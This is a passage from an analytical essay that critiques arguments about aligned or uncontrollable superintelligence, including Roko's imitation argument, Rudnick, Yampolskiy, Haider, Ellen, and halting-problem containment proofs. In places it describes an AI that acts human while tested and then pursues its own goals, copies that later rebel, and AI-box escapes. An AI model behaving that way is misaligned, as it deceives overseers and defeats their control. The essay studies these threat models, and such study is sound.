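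A common rough figure for the human brain is 10^15 FLOP per second, although estimates differ by orders of magnitude. On that figure, a year of thinking by eight billion people takes 2.5 × 10^32 FLOP, not counting the world's computers or weather. A limit of 10^35 FLOP therefore allows the detector about 400 runs, enough to notice a difference of about 5%. If each replacement can hide a difference of 5%, the bound guarantees nothing after twenty replacements. With the lower limit of 10^30 FLOP, the detector runs out of computation about a day and a half into its first run.

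Roko anticipated the complaint that simulating the whole world to test one copy is overkill. He replied that we could probably limit the detector to a local interface around each person, though the proof would be less clean. The detector could then run about three trillion trials of one person's year and detect differences of roughly one in two million. That would be enough to detect the biased voters, but still several hundred thousand times too coarse to guarantee a total below 1%.

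The induction works if the copies are exact, as Roko probably intended. Every step then contributes zero, however many there are. But the limit on the detector becomes irrelevant, and assuming exact copies is much stronger than the assumption he wrote down.

A commenter raised a related worry in the LessWrong discussion, comparing the copies to grains added to a sand pile, which looks stable until it collapses. Roko replied that a group of copies would have the same range of behaviour as the group of originals, like a thousand piles of sand from one well-mixed batch. He is right if the copies are exact. His argument also covers copies that behave normally until they hold most offices and then rebel, because the replacement that triggers the rebellion would make a difference large enough for the detector to register. The commenter's worry remains for approximate copies, since each replacement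 may make too small a difference to detect.

### Aligned with what?

Under the status-quo definition, current government is aligned whatever it does. If it has a one in ten chance of stumbling into nuclear war this century, a friendly AI must have the same chance, and an AI that reduced the risk to one in a hundred wouldn't count as friendly. Roko doesn't regard the status quo as safe. According to the episode description of Doom Debates' *Alignment is EASY and Roko's Basilisk is GOOD?!* (2025), he thinks the fighting over superintelligence poses a high near-term existential risk and humanity's course without AI poses an even higher one.

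The definition also fails the trivial-case check. A computer that nobody switches on leaves human government in place, so it gives exactly the outcome human government would have given. By the definition, it is friendly, even without any copies or a Turing test. The replacement argument is more interesting because its machines hold all the power, but the definition doesn't require that.

One commenter objected that the scheme only moves the alignment problem to another system, because human organisations are misaligned too. Dictators cling to power, officials take bribes, institutions chase targets that no longer measure what anyone cares about, and states build pyramids or commit genocide. Roko answered that the most important thing was for the outcome with AI to be at least as good as the outcome without it. He said he knew of nobody else who had suggested a system with that property, and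 that Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* would count it as a strong success.

It depends on what "without it" means. The current system of human government includes the states and companies that are building AI. Faithful copies of the people who run them would go on building it, with the same chance of disaster. Yudkowsky thinks that chance is very high, so he would hardly call reproducing it a success. He might well be satisfied with a world in which nobody builds dangerous AI, but the definition doesn't specify that world.

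The best-team definition avoids some of this, since a team that maximises a sensible U wouldn't start a nuclear war out of carelessness. How to choose U is a separate problem. Taken literally, the definition excludes an AI that scores higher than the best human team, because it requires the same score. Changing "the same" to "at least the same" would fix that, but the proof would still show only that an AI could achieve what humans could.

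It is therefore unclear how the result counts as a superintelligence. None of the copies is one, because a copy much cleverer than its original would fail the test. Bostrom's 1998 definition excludes organisations, although his later book allows for a "collective superintelligence", a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any existing system. A copy of today's governments doesn't outperform the originals. Conitzer expects a superintelligent AI to have options that humans could not have imagined, and both definitions leave out outcomes that only such options could reach.

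Roko has a reasonable reply for the best team. Its members need only be humanly possible, and don't have to be alive now or ever to have lived. The candidates include every team that produced humanity's achievements so far, and a great many better ones. He concludes that the best of them may not be the most powerful possible AI but would be "certainly vastly superhuman". He adds that people who campaign to stop AI are limiting the future to human teams anyway, and probably to poor ones. The cap also has the advantage of guaranteeing that the definition doesn't require anything impossible.

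He is probably right that ten billion people as able as the best scientists, all honest and all working towards the same goal, would be far more capable than anything seen yet. They might well count as a superintelligence in Bostrom's collective sense. But they would be much harder to copy than a living president, whom a developer can at least study. Nobody can record the behaviour of a person who has never existed, and nobody knows who belongs on the best team.

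### A test or a criterion

The longest argument under the post was about the word "test". One commenter pointed out that a smarter-than-human AI could recognise that it was being tested, imitate a human until the test was over, and then pursue its own goals. Roko replied that such an AI would have failed the strong Turing test, because it didn't do what the human would have done. The commenter answered that a test is something you do before it matters. If a teller passes a bank's "trustworthy teller test" and later empties the vault, it would be odd for the bank to say that the teller had failed the test.

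Roko said that his test is a mathematical criterion rather than a procedure, and that it exists whether or not anyone measures it, like a building's centre of mass. The commenter replied that the argument then amounts to "aligned AI = aligned AI". Roko disagreed because a human might also kill you if given the chance, and a copy must have the same probability of doing so.

Roko is right that his argument isn't circular. He assumes that machines can reproduce human behaviour, which is different from assuming that they would be good for us. But the commenter is right about the wording. Under the substitution check, "Turing-test-passing AI" becomes "AI that would do whatever a given person would do in any circumstances, with the same probabilities". The title's claim is then much weaker than it seems, because no test a lab could run would establish that an AI has this property.

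Another commenter asked how long the copy would go on behaving like the original. Roko conceded that nobody could guarantee this, but thought deception would be easier to prevent in an imitator, because developers could look for the smallest model that mimics the person, and a minimal model would have no room for exotic behaviour. This is doubtful, because the smallest model that fits a president's behaviour over a year without a nuclear crisis needn't contain anything about how that president would act in one.

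Roko also said that if the copy's behaviour is indistinguishable, what goes on inside it doesn't matter. When he asked about this more generally in *Is AI alignment a purely functional property?*, one respondent mostly agreed but noted that people could end up worse off by their own standards if the AI itself was suffering. That objection applies especially to copies of people, because billions of them might suffer as their originals do.

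### An assumption that could be false

This argument is better than a purely verbal one because it depends on a substantive assumption, that a machine could copy a person. Roko made the lookup table count as a superintelligence by definition, but a definition can't make this assumption true. Evidence can count for or against it, and people disagree about it. One commenter put the chance of an AI ever passing the strong test at under 1%, at least without a superintelligence's help, because there are so many possible detectors to fool. Roko considers it "rather mystical" to deny that such an AI could exist.

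He has also argued that current AI is already close to human. In a post that Marginal Revolution reproduced in *Roko on AI risk* (2025), he says large language models are "not that alien" because they are models of human language. This is some evidence that machines can resemble people in general, but much weaker evidence that they can copy one person in every situation, including those the person has never faced.

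Cohen and Hutter (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove a guarantee for an imperfect copy, even though one mistake by an imitator can lead to completely different events and the world may never reset. Their imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action the demonstrator might take. The probability left over is the chance that it asks the demonstrator what to do, so if its estimates add up to 90%, it asks 10% of the time. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, there is an upper limit on how likely it becomes with the imitator in charge, and that the requests for help quickly become rarer. The theorem doesn't give this protection against disasters the demonstrator would probably have caused anyway.

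Roko also separates two tasks that people often treat as one. The technical task is to make an accurate functional copy of a human, with adjustable personality, goals and motives. The political task is to arrange the copies into a system that serves our goals, and he thinks we can draw on the long history of arranging people into nations. The test doesn't cover adjusted copies, since a copy with altered motives no longer behaves like its original.

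During the discussion, Roko offered a more modest version of his claim. He said that if we can build a machine that makes human imitators, the technical side of alignment becomes mostly trivial, leaving ordinary politics and the task of stopping anyone else from building a superintelligent black box. The commenter who had pressed him about the word "test" replied that building the imitators, solving the politics and stopping everyone else are all hard, and that failure at any of them would be catastrophic. Roko suspected that building the imitators was by far the easiest of the three.

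## Arguments that superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition

Unlike Roko, who tried to prove that aligned superintelligence is possible, other writers have tried to prove that nobody could ever control a superintelligence, and some think the proof needs no evidence about actual machines. The purest example is Rudnick's *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* (2019). The control problem is how to get a superintelligence to do what its makers want. Rudnick holds that all superintelligent minds are "by definition, uncontrollable", meaning that there is no logically possible world in which humans control one. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had already called intelligence "inherently impossible to control", but Rudnick thought that nobody, including Kurzweil, had explained why.

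### Ten steps and one premise

Rudnick borrows Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and argues by contradiction:

1. A superintelligent AI is essentially more intelligent than every human.
2. Let *x* be a superintelligent AI.
3. Anyone who solves the control problem can in some way limit what *x* can do.
4. So if humans solve it, at least one human can limit what *x* can do.
5. Whoever limits what *x* can do is at least as intelligent as *x*.
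6. Suppose humans have solved the control problem. By step 4, some human has limited *x*.
7. By step 5, that human is at least as intelligent as *x*.
8. By step 1, *x* is then not superintelligent.
9. This contradicts step 2.
10. The supposition in step 6 is therefore false, and humans cannot solve the control problem.

Step 1 is true as a statement about what the word "superintelligent" means. Rudnick also treats it as a claim about the machine itself, comparing it with the fact that Socrates couldn't have failed to be human. The comparison is poor. A world chess champion must have won the title, but the person who is champion could have lost. Likewise, a machine that is superintelligent today may have been much less intelligent last year, and its makers could have set limits on it then. The proof doesn't need the stronger reading, but the possibility of setting limits early causes trouble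 for the proof later.

Step 5 does all the work. Write L(*y*, *x*) for "*y* limits what *x* can do" and I(*y*) for the intelligence of *y*. The step then reads:

if L(*y*, *x*), then I(*y*) ≥ I(*x*).

By step 1, I(*y*) < I(*x*) for every human *y*, so the second half of the conditional in step 5 is false for every human. The conditional can then be true for humans only if its first half is false too. Given step 1, step 5 is therefore equivalent, for humans, to the claim that no human limits *x*, which is the conclusion. Someone who doubts the conclusion has no reason to grant step 5 unless it has independent support.

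### Ants, boxes and chess

Such support could have come from a general law that nothing can limit a more intelligent creature, but Rudnick sees that this law is false. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* is less intelligent than an ant, yet it controls the ants it infects. It makes them climb and bite down on a leaf, where it grows out of their bodies and spreads to other ants. It seems to work through the ant's muscles, since researchers have found it there and not in the brain.

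Rudnick replies that step 5 concerns only superintelligences, so a case about ants can't refute it. He correctly points out that the restricted claim is weaker than the general law, but this makes it harder to refute, not better supported. A chemist might claim that no metal floats on water, learn that sodium does, and then claim only that no undiscovered metal floats. This removes sodium as a counterexample, but it also removes iron and lead as evidence. Rudnick's restriction likewise excludes every observed case of one creature limiting another, and nobody had observed a superintelligence when he wrote.

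He admits that he doesn't know why superintelligences should be special. He suggests that limits may become impossible to impose above some threshold of intelligence, much as consciousness seems to appear in creatures with enough brain power. This may be right, but a guess can't establish what holds in every possible world.

He also relies on two analogies. One is an experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and talked by text to a gatekeeper, who would earn $10 for keeping him in. Yudkowsky talked his way out in both games Rudnick cites. Rudnick infers that a superintelligence at the bottom of the ocean, connected to the surface only by a text terminal, would almost certainly escape too. This is a good reason not to rely on gatekeepers, but it doesn't show that a box with no terminal and a battery that lasts a minute must fail. A machine in that box would be useless, but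 people would have limited what it can do, which is impossible according to step 5.

The second analogy is a game of chess against AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human. Rudnick says that a person can't win a fair game against it, but might win by taking days over each move while AlphaZero gets minutes, or by using a stronger computer. He then describes control as a larger game in which the only rules are the laws of physics. But those laws allow the same cheats, and they also allow a machine's makers to write its program, choose its goals, and decide how much hardware it gets before the game starts. These advantages, which no chess player has, may not be enough, but the analogy gives no reason to think that intelligence alone decides the result.

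### Limits that have to last forever

Rudnick considers two objections he regards as strong. First, people might give a machine a goal while it is no cleverer than they are, and the machine might keep that goal as it improves itself. Yudkowsky and Bostrom illustrate this with Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill anyone and so would refuse to press a button that would make him want to. Second, a superintelligence might consent to a limit. If engineers emulated a human brain on very fast hardware and asked it not to harm people, it would be logically possible for it to agree.

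Rudnick grants that a goal set early and the machine's own consent are both logically possible limits on a superintelligence, and that a single counterexample would refute step 5. He responds by changing what counts as control. Steps 3 and 5 now concern only "significant" limits, which exist only because of human intervention, unlike the speed of light, and last as long as the superintelligence does. He argues that a goal set early doesn't qualify because it lasts only while the machine wants to keep it, and because it could change by accident, as when brain damage alters a person's values or a cosmic ray flips a bit in a machine's memory. Consent doesn't qualify either, since the machine could withdraw it.

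These replies show that a limit might lapse, but the proof requires that it must. Suppose a superintelligence keeps the goal its makers gave it for ten years, until a meteorite destroys it. The goal was a limit set by people and lasted as long as the machine, so it was significant by Rudnick's definition. This story contains no contradiction, and one such story is enough to refute a claim of logical impossibility.

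Rudnick could tighten the definition so that a limit is significant only if it couldn't possibly fail. But under that definition nobody would control a pocket calculator, because a cosmic ray can flip one of its bits. The stricter definition would also rule out his own exception, that a "super-superintelligence" could control an ordinary superintelligence, because that control might fail too.

Rudnick's argument does even worse on the rival-meaning check. He opens with Bostrom's version of the problem, which is how a project's sponsor can ensure that the superintelligence it builds would realize the sponsor's goals. A machine that shared those goals and kept them would realize them even if no one could restrain it. Rudnick even allows that people might create a friendly AI using a limit that could fail, though he thinks it would be hard to convince anyone that the danger was over. So his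 conclusion is compatible with a superintelligence that treats people well for as long as it exists.

### Four ways to stop a car

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has probably done more than anyone to promote the view that AI is uncontrollable. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy 2020) collects earlier statements of this view, several of which rest on definitions. One writer describes superhuman intelligences as "by definition capable of escaping any artificial constraints created by human designers". On that definition, a machine that couldn't escape its constraints wouldn't be a superhuman intelligence, however good it was at other tasks, such as proving theorems.

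Yampolskiy himself complains that such statements lack rigor, and he tries to do better by distinguishing four kinds of control. He imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and pulls in at the next rest stop |
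| Delegated | Waits for no command and stops at a gym, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout |

The distinctions are useful because many people who want an aligned AI would be content with the car that stops at the rest stop and horrified by the one that takes them to the gym. Someone who says only that AI should be "under control" hasn't said which kind of control they mean.

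He then argues that no kind of control can combine safety and control with "100% certainty". He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who solved that could also handle easier cases. This reasoning is fair for solutions but not for proofs of impossibility, because easier cases may be solvable even if the hardest one isn't.

### An order that nobody can obey

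Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox in which someone gives the machine the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has done as it was told. Either way it fails to follow the order, so he concludes that it isn't under explicit control.

The paradox of the order "Disobey!" is sound, but it has nothing to do with superintelligence. Neither a private nor a dog can obey that order. Yampolskiy says a simple tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable in every sense. If we added a box for typing orders and typed "Disobey!", the program couldn't obey, although it would play exactly as before.

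The problem also disappears if we restrict which orders people can give the machine. A car with a brake pedal and a steering wheel responds to the driver, who can't use either one to tell it to disobey. Even a car that understands English can stop whenever someone says "stop" and reply to "Disobey!" that the order makes no sense. Most passengers would call that car controllable. Under the substitution check, "explicit control is impossible" becomes "no machine can obey every order, including orders that contradict themselves", which engineers can accept without changing their designs.

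Yampolskiy concedes that literal obedience isn't a desirable kind of control, since orders can be ambiguous or conflict with each other. The paradox therefore refutes the possibility of a kind of control that he doesn't recommend.

Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control concerns Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were". Yampolskiy replies that such people would be so different from us that the machine would be serving someone else, and might have to replace or rewire present-day humans to satisfy them. This is a serious worry about that proposal, but he then generalizes it by saying that an ideal adviser would by definition have values "superior but different from ours", because an adviser with the same values wouldn't be very useful. That is wrong, because an adviser who shares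 our values can still be useful by knowing more than we do. A navigator who wants to reach the same port as the captain is useful because she knows where the rocks are.

Yampolskiy treats implicit and aligned control as compromises between the two extremes, each giving up some safety for some control and guaranteeing neither. He offers no separate proof that they fail, although most people would choose the cars that illustrate them, which stop on the shoulder and at the rest stop. Failure at both ends of a scale doesn't imply failure in the middle. Yampolskiy partly concedes this when he says that a system at some balance point could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk.

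The same paper contains a better argument. People sometimes give malicious orders, and a machine that obeys them is unsafe, but one that refuses them has taken a decision away from people. This is a real conflict, and designers have to settle whose orders a machine should refuse and when. But it isn't unique to superintelligence. A kitchen knife can be used however its holder wants, so it isn't perfectly safe either. If "control" means that a thing does whatever its holder wants, and "safety" means that it never does harm, then no useful tool can be both controlled and safe.

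### Control as prediction

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment* (2024), Haider builds on Yampolskiy's work and states the standard for control more openly. Haider defines "complete control" as the ability to predict an AI's actions fully and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in all possible scenarios. Haider argues that five obstacles make this unattainable, including the paradoxical order and the undecidability results discussed in the next section.

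A chess program fails the standard in the first half of this definition as soon as it can beat its programmer. Any machine that knows more than its operators also fails it automatically, regardless of how it treats them.

Safety doesn't generally require prediction. The chess programmer can't foresee her program's next move, but she can ensure that it is legal by adding a simple routine that rejects illegal moves. Haider quotes the computer scientist Gerwin Klein, who said that if a system can have truly unexpected behavior, "then by definition you cannot verify that it is safe". This is true if "truly unexpected" means that the system might do anything at all, but not if the surprises stay within known bounds, as they do in chess. It is much harder to say whether anyone could set such bounds for a superintelligence that acts in the world, because the world has no short list of legal moves.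 But that difficulty comes from the world's complexity, not from the meaning of "control".

Like Yampolskiy, Haider compares the order "Disobey this order" to the sentence in Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable. The comparison is misleading because the order resembles the liar paradox, "This sentence is false", which leads to a contradiction whether we call it true or false. Gödel's sentence says in effect that the system can't prove it, which is true if the system is consistent, and the system can still prove that 2 + 2 = 4. Haider's own example of explicit control is a set of hard-coded rules that remove social media posts containing certain keywords. Such a filter can't receive that order, so the paradox can't arise for it.

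Haider sensibly recommends giving up on perfect containment and focusing on monitoring, human oversight and catching deviations early, while accepting a small rate of error. Many people who work on controlling AI would describe their aim the same way, so they weren't trying to achieve the perfect containment that Haider has shown to be impossible.

### Machinery that needs no people

Remmelt Ellen makes a more substantial argument in *The Control Problem* (2023), and credits its technical reasoning to his mentor, Forrest Landry. Ellen insists on defining terms before arguing about them, and he defines AGI as self-sufficient learning machinery. It runs, maintains and produces its own parts without people, learns across many domains, and consists of hard artificial materials such as silicon. A fully automated corporation or economy would qualify.

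Several things follow from this definition with little further argument. The machinery doesn't depend on people to survive. Parts wear out, so it must be able to replace them, which means running mines, chemical plants and chip factories. Because it learns, its code will change in ways that nobody wrote down in advance.

Ellen's definition also excludes some superintelligences. A machine that outthinks everyone but relies on power stations that people run is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense but isn't AGI in Ellen's, so his argument doesn't show that such a machine would be uncontrollable. He could reply that it wouldn't stay dependent for long, since companies are already replacing workers with machines, but that reply relies on an economic forecast rather than on his definition.

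Nor does self-sufficiency imply that the machinery would kill anyone. For that, Ellen relies on a process he calls substrate-needs convergence, which involves four claims about the world:

- The machinery's parts have far more side effects than it can detect and correct.
- Some of these side effects help the parts that caused them to survive or multiply, so such parts become more common.
- The conditions that favor artificial parts, such as the heat and toxic chemicals of chip-making, are deadly to people.
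- No system of correction can hold this process back indefinitely.

If all four are true, the machinery eventually makes the Earth uninhabitable for humans, whatever goals it started with. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

Ellen uses "control" in an unusual sense, to mean a feedback loop in which the machinery senses its surroundings, models them, simulates the effects of its actions, compares these with a standard and corrects them. Ellen's claim is that a superintelligence would not be clever enough to restrain itself, which differs from Rudnick's claim that it would be too clever for people to restrain.

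The two arguments conflict, so combining them doesn't make the case stronger. Ellen compares the process to *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, so that cats eat them and the parasite can reproduce. He takes this as evidence that tiny pieces of code favored by evolution can take over the functions of far more capable hosts. If mindless selection can divert a superintelligence from its goals, then something less intelligent can limit what a superintelligence does, and Rudnick's step 5 is false.

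### Whether selection must win

The argument depends mostly on the fourth claim. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), a summary that Ellen helped to edit, sets out the argument in nine steps. The fifth is that a superintelligence would need more control to preserve its goals against evolution than any system could have. Proponents in the discussion agreed that this was the crux. The post is meant only to make the argument plausible, so it doesn't prove this step. When a reader asked for a link to a proof, a proponent replied that the reasoning was unfamiliar and took long conversations to convey, and asked for patience.

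Ellen argues informally that control can't keep up with evolution. Both work through feedback, but control works only through a limited set of sensors, computations and actuators, while evolution works through every physical effect the system's parts have.

The difference in scope is real, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature without tracking individual air molecules. Untracked effects matter only if they include changes that parts pass on to their successors, that spread, and that do serious harm before anything detects them. Good copying can make such changes very rare. Suppose a machine stores three copies of each bit of its blueprints, each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and the machine uses the majority value. That value is wrong about three times in a trillion, or about once in 10^17 with five copies.

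A proponent granted that this works well for bits, but asked how it would work for a large neural network or an automated economy, where the code keeps changing and it is unclear what counts as an error. Nobody has a full answer, but the question is about engineering, so a definition can't settle it.

One commenter said that the argument seemed to describe an incompetent superintelligence that hadn't devoted enough attention to catching these problems. The summary's author answered that using its resources better wouldn't help because the task was impossible in principle, but that claim still needs a proof. Another commenter pointed out that people run complicated systems with very low failure rates by using backups and leaving margins for error. A proponent responded with the example of a Boeing airliner that lost a door in flight, even though the company had tightened its procedures after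 two earlier crashes. The case shows that careful organizations overlook things, but not that they must eventually overlook something that kills everyone.

Mitchell, a commenter who discussed the argument at length with Ellen, asked why a civilization of machines couldn't have a lasting taboo against exploiting the Earth, as most Hindus have against eating cattle. Ellen answered that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, that cows and humans need similar conditions, and that nearly every part of the machinery would have to observe the taboo. Mitchell's more general objection was that success seemed "just contingent". Mitchell argued that some minds in some worlds could manage the problem and others couldn't, and that one could surely describe simple worlds in which machinery kept its goals. If so, the claim isn't a logical truth, and Ellen has to show that the problem can't be managed in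 our world.

The phrase "over the long term" is also ambiguous. Ellen says that the chance of extinction converges toward certainty, and that the long term means infinite time in theory but decades to centuries in practice. If the risk is fixed at *p* each year, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows, however small *p* is. This is equally true of humanity without any AI. Over 500 years, though, a yearly risk of one in a million gives only about a 0.05% chance of disaster. And if the risk keeps falling, disaster may never become certain. A risk of 1% in the first century that halves in every later century adds up to less than 2% over all time. Ellen's case therefore depends on another empirical claim, that selection pushes the risk up faster than the machinery can bring it down.

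The 2024 discussion again involved arguments from definition. One commenter imagined an aligned superintelligence that foresees its own corruption and shuts itself down, like a kind villager who learns that a werewolf's bite will turn him into a killer. A proponent objected that this "smuggled" the conclusion into the premise by assuming that the machine was aligned and would stay so. The commenter replied that the machine in the story didn't stay aligned, and that the post itself had started from an aligned one. The proponent then argued that artificiality defines an artificial superintelligence as much as intelligence does, and that no amount of intelligence could compensate for it. The claim about artificiality is true by definition, but the claim that intelligence couldn't compensate for it is not, because the word "artificial" doesn't imply that a machine will inevitably poison the biosphere.

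### Who has to prove what

Another commenter doubted that a superintelligence would find it hard to keep its successors aligned. Ellen replied that "the burden of proof is on you", since the commenter was in effect claiming that engineers could remove a risk of extinction. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* likewise puts the burden on skeptics to explain why the machinery would leave any part of the biosphere alone forever. Yampolskiy also complains that nobody has published a rigorous argument that the control problem is solvable even in principle.

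Whether this is fair depends on what the other person is claiming. Someone who wants to build self-sufficient machinery should have to show that it is safe, just as a drug company must show that a new drug is safe before selling it. But a regulator that rejects a drug for lack of evidence has not shown that the drug is harmful. Ellen claims to know that the machinery would necessarily cause extinction, and a skeptic can reject that claim without showing that the machinery is safe.

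Ellen distinguishes "uncontainability", meaning that nobody can give a valid guarantee that the risk of extinction stays below some reasonable level, from "convergence", meaning that extinction is bound to happen. A machine could be uncontainable in this sense and never harm anyone, because a missing guarantee is a gap in what people know. Ellen thinks uncontainability alone is reason enough never to come near building AGI. That argument is more persuasive because it needs much less than a theorem about evolution.

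Ellen has also asked the other side to define its terms. In *What do you mean with 'alignment is solvable in principle'?* (2025), he observes that researchers often assert this in one confident sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy, such as that intelligent humans can align with one another. He offers his own definitions, under which alignment means, at a minimum, controlling the machinery's parts as they change, so that with some guaranteed high probability they don't cause human extinction. This standard is far more modest than obedience to every order or perfect prediction, and a proof that no machine could meet it would be important. Mitchell told him that his considerations pointed at best to "practical unsolvability", and that they would work better as reasons to think that building such machines is unwise. Ellen replied that practical unsolvability would also be enough to justify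 restricting AI development.

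## Proofs from the halting problem and Rice's theorem

Rudnick, Yampolskiy and Ellen each relied on a premise that a skeptic could reject. Other arguments start from the undisputed fact that no computer can answer certain questions about programs. Alan Turing proved a result of this kind in 1936, and several writers have since tried to extend it to superintelligence. The theorems are correct, so any fault must lie in how the writers connect them to machines people might build.

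### Programs that never stop

Some programs finish, such as one that adds two numbers and prints the sum, and others run forever, such as one that counts upwards without limit. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that takes any program and any input and always answers correctly, in a finite time, whether the program will stop. Running the program isn't enough, because one that is still going after a year might stop the next day or never.

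Turing showed that no such procedure exists. Suppose someone had one, called H. We could then write a program G that takes the text of a program *p* and does the following:

1. G asks H whether *p* would stop if it received its own text as input.
2. If H answers yes, G runs forever.
3. If H answers no, G stops.

We give G its own text as input. If H outputs that G will stop, G runs forever, and if H outputs that G will run forever, G stops. H is wrong either way, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right. Logicians therefore call the halting problem undecidable.

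Henry Gordon Rice generalized this result in 1953. If a yes-or-no question is about a program's behavior, and the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, then no procedure answers it correctly for every program. One such question is whether a program ever prints "hello". To find out whether some program M stops, we could write a new program that runs M silently and then prints "hello". The new program prints "hello" if and only if M stops, so a procedure that answered the "hello" question for every program would also solve the halting problem. Questions about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, can still be easy.

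A single case can be trivial or very hard. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program will open the safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and the conjecture was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote.

### Harm that waits for a calculation

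The best-known application to AI is by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Their proof has the same structure as the "hello" example, with harm in place of the greeting:

1. Let Harm(R, D) be a procedure that decides, for any program R and input D, whether running R on D will harm humans.
2. Let HaltHarm(T, I) be a program that runs a computation T on input I and then calls HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.
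3. T harms nobody by itself, because it has no contact with the outside world. So HaltHarm does harm if and only if T stops on I.
4. Harm could therefore tell us whether any T stops on any I. Since nothing can do that, Harm doesn't exist.

This argument is valid, but it concerns programs in general. Two definitions connect it to superintelligence. A "superintelligent machine" is a programmable machine that receives the state of the world as input, acts on the world according to its program's output, and can simulate a universal Turing machine, so it can run any program. Such a machine is "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise".

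The definition of a superintelligent machine doesn't require any intelligence. Apart from its limited memory, an office computer with a camera and a printer meets it, because it can run any program and act on the world. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine, so a person working by hand meets the definition too. If we substitute the definition for the word, the conclusion is that no single procedure can decide, for every program a general-purpose computer might run, whether that program will do harm, which is true regardless of any idea of superintelligence.

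The paper's definition of "containable" is further from ordinary usage than it looks. A strategy that blocks every program would prevent all harm, but it doesn't count as containment because it also blocks harmless programs. Before the proof, the paper considers whether experts could verify that a superintelligence people have already confined perfectly is harmless before letting it out. The proof rules out an infallible test for release, so a machine could be impossible to "contain" in this sense even if its confinement works.

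The proof also makes harm unusually easy to stop. It represents harm as an explicit operation, HarmHumans(), so a guard could let any program run and step in when the program calls it, without predicting anything. Real harm isn't labeled this way, and a guard may not recognize it in time. This is a serious problem for supervising a superintelligence, but it is unrelated to the halting problem.

### The order of the quantifiers

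The paper defines a machine as containable if some strategy works for that machine. Its corollary is that no single procedure works for every program and input, which doesn't imply that any particular machine is uncontainable.

An interpreter that runs whatever program it receives but skips every call to HarmHumans() can still simulate a universal machine, so it meets the definition of a superintelligent machine. We can see from its code that it never calls the harmful routine, whatever its input. The strategy of always allowing it to run therefore contains it perfectly.

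Let C(V, *p*) mean that procedure V judges program *p* correctly. What the proof establishes is

for every V there is a *p* such that not C(V, *p*).

Readers easily take it to mean

there is a *p* such that, for every V, not C(V, *p*).

The two statements differ in the same way as "no key opens every lock" and "some lock has no key". Here the second statement is false, because one procedure could call every program safe and another could call every program harmful, and one of the two would be right about any given program.

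Such lucky verdicts are useless, so suppose we accept only methods that never clear a harmful program. The theorem then has more force, because any fixed method of this kind will fail to clear some safe programs. But it may clear a great many others, and when it misses a safe program, people can look for a better method. To conclude that nobody can certify a superintelligence, one would have to show that no acceptable method can clear any superintelligent program, and the proof from the halting problem includes no argument for that.

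Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made the same point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They observed that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, engineers want to know about particular programs, and they can write those programs to be easy to check.

Alfonseca and colleagues unintentionally provide a good example. A busy beaver is a machine that writes more symbols before stopping than any other machine with the same number of internal states. No general procedure identifies them all, and they report that about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, although nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof, though the general problem remains undecidable.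 The proof confirmed that the five-state champion is a machine found in 1989, which stops after 47,176,870 steps.

The paper also uses Rice's theorem to suggest that we may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived, since displaying superintelligence is a property that some programs have and others lack. By the same reasoning, no procedure can decide for every program whether it ever plays a legal game of chess, yet people can easily tell that AlphaZero does.

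### What the paper claimed and what people heard

The published paper is more carefully worded than its title. A note explains that we can still predict whether some programs will halt, and that the halting theorem shows only that we can't do so for every program. Alfonseca and colleagues say that in practice people would, at best, have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. They point out that we run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety, although they doubt that this practical safety will extend to superintelligence. They conclude that mathematics limits our ability to use one AI to guarantee zero catastrophic risk from another.

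The 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, had the same title as the 2021 paper but lacked some of these qualifications. Its abstract called containment impossible in principle, whereas the 2021 abstract says this only of "total containment". The preprint also lacked the note about halting.

The qualifications mostly disappeared when others announced the result. IMDEA Networks, the institute of one of the coauthors, reported in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* that the team had shown it "would not be possible to control a superintelligent AI". ProcessOnline made the same claim in its headline, *Super-intelligent AI would be uncontrollable*, although the article correctly explained that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would produce harm. Mind Matters (2022), discussing an article in ScienceAlert, misstated the halting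 problem itself by describing it as "not logically possible to know whether a computer program will stop", when we often do know whether a particular program will stop.

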